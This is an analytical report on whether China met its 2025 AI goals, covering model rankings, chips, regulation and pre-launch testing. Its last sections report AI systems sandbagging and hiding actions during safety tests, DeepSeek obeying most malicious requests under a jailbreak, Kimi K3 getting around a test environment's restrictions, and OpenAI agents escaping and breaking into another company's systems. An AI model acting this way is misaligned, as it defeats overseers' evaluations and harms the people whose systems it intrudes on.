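|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | over 1,300 | under 1,000 | about 85% or more |
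| February 2025 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 56% |

None of these dates is the end of 2025, but Stanford HAI found that the gap stayed between near zero and a few percent for the year to March 2026, so Chinese models were close behind the leaders at the deadline.

Arena measures which answers people prefer, though, and casual users may not notice that one model is much better at difficult programming or research. In an analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that companies can test several variants of a model on the site before it goes on the public leaderboard, and that access to Arena's data helps them do well.

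The United States still releases more of the important models than China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025. Its staff choose the models by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art results and citations, so small differences mean little. OpenAI had 19 models on the list, Google had 12 and Alibaba had 11.

China's clearest lead was in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Alibaba's Qwen3 was the top open-weight model on Arena in the second half of 2025, and GLM-5, from the Beijing company Z.ai, held that position in March 2026. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so China's strongest rivals mostly weren't competing in this category. The lead still counts towards the goal, which called for China to be world-leading only in "some technologies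 and applications".

Driverless taxis are almost a second example, since China was near the front in 2025 but not clearly leading. Baidu's Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides that year, an average of about 210,000 a week, while its American rival Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week.

### How far behind Chinese models are in late 2026

Most estimates of the gap in months compare open-weight models with closed ones. These estimates are a rough guide to China's position because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

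Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. A Mozilla report also put China's open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The longer estimate may be closer to the truth because developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by accident. The post found the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

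The most recent estimate of the lag is slightly shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Kimi also shows how quickly a ranking can change. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index when it launched in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Just before the launch, the best open-weight model had been 12 points behind the leader. By early December, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had narrowed and widened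 again in about six weeks as American companies released newer models.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and says the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that Alibaba has not released the weights. If Chinese companies keep more of their best models closed, estimates based on open-weight models will start to overstate China's lag.

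There is disagreement about how much of this progress is original. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, She Zongming (2026) replied that K3.1 Pro had improved even after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot credits the gains of the previous version, K3, to its own design changes, including a form of attention, the mechanism that relates each word to the others, that needs less computation. Distillation alone would not produce a new architecture, but neither point rules it out, because Moonshot could have collected data before the defences improved and a company can combine distillation with new designs.

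### Chips and the high-end value chain

The plan's 2025 goal for industry was to enter "the global high-end value chain". Chinese model developers arguably did, since they compete with the best American companies, but chip makers had not by the deadline.

In its 2025 task list, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) asks for training chips that reach at least 90% of the 16-bit performance of "internationally advanced" chips by 2027. The target is strong evidence that Chinese chips had not reached that level in 2025.

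Outside estimates suggest that the gap was large. Huawei's Ascend 910C runs language models at about 60–70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, according to *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026). Its throughput on 4-bit numbers, a format that newer chips use to run models faster, is about one-seventh that of Nvidia's newer B300. The estimates are rough, but even a large error would leave Huawei well behind.

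Sales inside China look much better. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), though Huawei acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to establish. Hart gives a projection of roughly 60% of the Chinese market for Ascend by the end of 2026. Biren, another Chinese chip maker, increased its revenue nearly twentyfold or more in a year, to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026.

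Those sales are weak evidence of a place in the global value chain. Chinese customers bought from Huawei partly because American export controls had kept Nvidia's best chips out of the Chinese market. Abroad, where buyers can choose, Huawei was still exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power and Huawei a small but growing share.

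Manufacturing is the main constraint. TSMC still makes almost every leading AI chip, and Huawei now depends on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with older technology. Huawei connects large numbers of weaker chips into clusters that work as one machine. This can make up for the chips' lower speed, but it takes more of them and usually more electricity. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027, but The Straits Times expected Huawei to remain behind Nvidia's top products.

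Chinese AI companies also rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which gave them the computing power without importing the hardware. Because some of the success of Chinese models depended on American chips, a small gap between Chinese and American models is poor evidence that Chinese chips are nearly as good as American ones.

The United States has moved to close that route. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The effect will depend on how many licences Washington grants and how fast Huawei can increase production. If Moonshot loses access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in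 The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

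## The governance system promised for 2025

China met the modest 2020 goal of initial ethical norms and rules "in some areas". It probably also met the 2025 goal of an "initial" system of laws, norms and policies, although it still had no general AI law in late 2026. It only partly met the goal of being able to assess and control AI security. At the end of 2025, Chinese regulators were much better at checking a chatbot's answers about politics than at assessing whether a model was dangerous.

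### Norms and rules by 2020

In June 2019 an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight principles for governing AI. They include fairness, respect for privacy, shared responsibility, and systems that people can audit and control. The principles carry no penalties, but the State Council had asked only for initial norms.

Binding rules were also in force in three areas by 2020, which is enough to meet the plan's wording of "some areas". From 2018, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads had to keep a person in the driver's seat. The E-Commerce Law of 2019 required platforms that personalise search results to offer untargeted results as well. From January 2020, online audio and video services had to label fake recordings made with deep learning.

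Technology standards were late. The State Council had wanted an initial set by 2020, but that summer five agencies issued a guide that set 2023 as the target date for an initial AI standards system.

### What China had built by 2025

Most of the system dates from after 2020.

| In force from | Instrument | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethics code | People keep final responsibility and can refuse, leave or stop an AI system |
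| March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | Users can switch off personalisation; influential services register their algorithms |
| January 2023 | Rules on synthetic media | Providers label deepfakes and check users' identities |
| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Training data must be lawful and output must respect "core socialist values"; influential services need a security assessment |
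| December 2023 | Rules on research ethics | Institutions doing sensitive AI research set up ethics committees |
| September 2025 | Labelling rules | AI-generated content carries visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata |
| November 2025 | National standard on generative AI security | Sets out how to check training data and test answers |
| January 2026 | AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | The state supports AI research and strengthens risk monitoring |

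The ethics code came from the same committee as the 2019 principles and also has no penalties. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the work on the rules for algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and labelling.

These rules have had uneven effects. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that the algorithm rules pushed platforms to let users turn off recommendations. Other clauses, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The rules also created a register of algorithms, which the CAC later adapted for generative AI. Enforcement became stricter in 2026, especially for the labelling rules, according to the consultancy guide *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026).

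China has also led the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular sectors such as smart cities, according to its market regulator, cited in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The count measures influence in standards bodies and doesn't show how many companies follow the standards.

### Do these rules count as laws?

The 2025 goal called for 法律法规, "laws and regulations". In strict Chinese usage, "regulations" (法规) are only those issued by the State Council or passed by local legislatures. Most of China's AI rules belong to a lower category, 规章, or ministry rules. A ministry rule can create only light penalties, such as warnings and limited fines, so the regulator has to rely on a higher law for anything heavier.

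Even on a strict reading, a few laws and regulations qualify. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has an article on automated decisions, which bans unreasonable price differences between customers. A State Council regulation on network data, in force since January 2025, requires providers of generative AI to manage the security of their training data. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed local regulations to promote the AI industry in 2022.

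The new article in the Cybersecurity Law is the clearest example of a national law addressing AI by name. According to *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025), a spokesman for the legislature said before the amendment was adopted that it would respond to the challenges AI poses online and promote AI's healthy development. The legislature passed the amendment on 28 October 2025, but it took effect on 1 January 2026, a day after the deadline. The AI article also mostly describes what the state will support and places no specific duty on AI companies.

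The case for calling the goal met is that the State Council promised only an "initial" system and never promised a single AI law. In Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defends the piecemeal approach. Zhi argues that industries use AI so differently that a general law written too early would contain little but principles, while targeted rules can address problems as they appear. A general law could follow once courts and local governments had more experience. But in the same interview, Zhi wants the rules on registration, transparency and security assessment moved to a higher legal level to give them more authority, and so seems to accept that ministry rules are a weak foundation.

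The evidence that China missed this goal comes largely from the government's own statements. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang said this would build the "four beams and eight pillars" of the system of AI laws and regulations, a Chinese expression for a building's main frame. It's hard to argue that the system was in place in 2025 if its main parts were still to come in November 2026.

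China probably met the goal. By the deadline it clearly had ethical norms, policies and some legal provisions, which is about as much as "initial establishment" requires. But the laws are the least developed part of the system, and a reader who takes "laws" to mean a statute with real duties for AI developers could reasonably say China missed that part.

### The AI law that hasn't arrived

The State Council's 2024 legislative plan listed a draft of a general AI law among the bills being prepared for the legislature, according to National Law Review. Its 2025 plan lists 16 bills to submit and 25 more to prepare, none of which is an AI law.

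The idea returned in May 2026, when the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Under the legislature's more cautious plan, the responsible bodies were to research and draft the legislation, and any review would depend on circumstances. In July an NDRC spokesman again promised to speed up the AI law, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

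No bill had followed by early November. Lawmakers passed several laws at a session that closed on 6 November, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). They did ratify an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. An AI law in 2026 now looks very unlikely.

AI provisions may become law sooner through legislation for particular sectors. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which lawmakers reviewed in August 2026, has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions* (2026).

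### Why regulation loosened and tightened

Singer and Sheehan explain the delay as part of a cycle. They argue that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind and need growth. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

From 2017 to early 2020, China saw itself as catching up, so it invested heavily and regulated little. A crackdown followed and lasted until late 2022. Chinese companies led the world in face recognition, and GDP grew by 8.4% in 2021, so leaders thought China could withstand strict rules. The CAC wrote the rules on algorithms and synthetic media in these years, and discussion of a general AI law grew.

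ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence, just as the economy weakened. Youth unemployment had reached 21.3% by June 2023. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and output, which no developer of a large language model could have done. Chinese academics criticised the draft in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied against it in private, and the version published in July was much less strict. The government also put off the general AI law and made incremental changes instead.

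The fourth period began with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. For the first time since 2017, the two factors conflicted, because AI companies were strong while the economy was weak. Singer and Sheehan did not predict which would have more influence. Since then, the labelling rules have taken effect, enforcement has increased and the AI law is back on the agenda. These changes fall short of another crackdown, but they suggest that confidence has had more influence.

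The cycle explains well why the CAC softened the generative AI rules, but less well why it drafted such strict rules five months after ChatGPT's release, when China felt behind. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang offers another explanation in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). China's newest five-year plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", which Zhang describes as letting a technology develop and stepping in quickly once concrete risks appear. That would account for both the fast draft and the missing law, since sweeping legislation tends to come only after problems are obvious. The two explanations are compatible, and four periods are too few to test either properly.

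### What a company must do before launch

The procedure for generative AI is the best evidence that China can assess AI systems. It applies to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot. Research and internal company use are exempt.

The company starts by assessing itself. TC260, a national standards committee that works with the CAC, published detailed instructions for this in February 2024, and they formed the basis of the national standard that took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, the company must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of its training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering.

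Next, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight concern banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 are commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Each banned-content or discrimination risk needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20.

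The company then draws at least 1,000 questions from this bank, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably.

Two further tests check when the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. Without this set, a company could pass with a model that avoided every political subject.

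Finally, the company files the results, its test questions and its keyword list with the CAC's provincial office. Officials test the model with their own questions before the case goes to the national regulator. Though called filing, the procedure works like a licence, because the company can't launch the service to the public until the CAC accepts the filing. An app built on a model that has already passed usually needs only a simpler local registration.

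China had a working system for assessing content and training data well before the 2025 deadline. Singer and Sheehan report that the CAC's specialised teams focused on politically sensitive questions, and that 302 services were filed, 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The system was still running in July 2026, when Apple Intelligence was one of two services newly filed in Shanghai, according to a Yicai headline (2026).

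### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or about a model evading human control. A company could pass every required test without measuring any of these.

A Chinese AI safety framework published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second version, published a year later, added the principle of "preventing loss of control". But the framework is only guidance, and companies don't have to test for the risks it describes.

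By the 2025 deadline, researchers in China could also assess dangerous AI capabilities, at least roughly. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It concluded that none of the models had crossed its "red lines". However, regulators did not require such tests before models were released.

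China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to government support credible. But it is a network of existing institutions and has no known power to examine a model before release. Around the same time, 16 Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments similar to those companies from around the world had made in Seoul in 2024.

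In July 2024, less than 18 months before the end of 2025, the Communist Party's leadership was still calling for China to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Two years later, Chinese authorities had only started building a benchmark to evaluate the safety of AI models, covering subjects such as data leaks and hallucinations, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

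TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that detect a safety test and deliberately perform worse or hide what they have done, and acknowledges that this makes evaluations less reliable. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of control than the 2017 plan's drafters probably imagined. Developers everywhere face this problem, so it would be unfair to count it against China alone.

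Outside evaluations of Chinese models have mostly been unfavourable. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. That gap is too large to dismiss, even though the testers work for a rival government. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai grades in the D range for safety practices. It graded the American companies Meta and xAI about as low.

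In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, The Straits Times reported. American developers also had trouble controlling their AI. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped and broken into another company's systems.

China's strength in open-weight models makes control even harder. The CAC assesses a finished service, including its keyword filters, but those filters aren't part of the model weights that users download. TC260 acknowledges that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy already in use.
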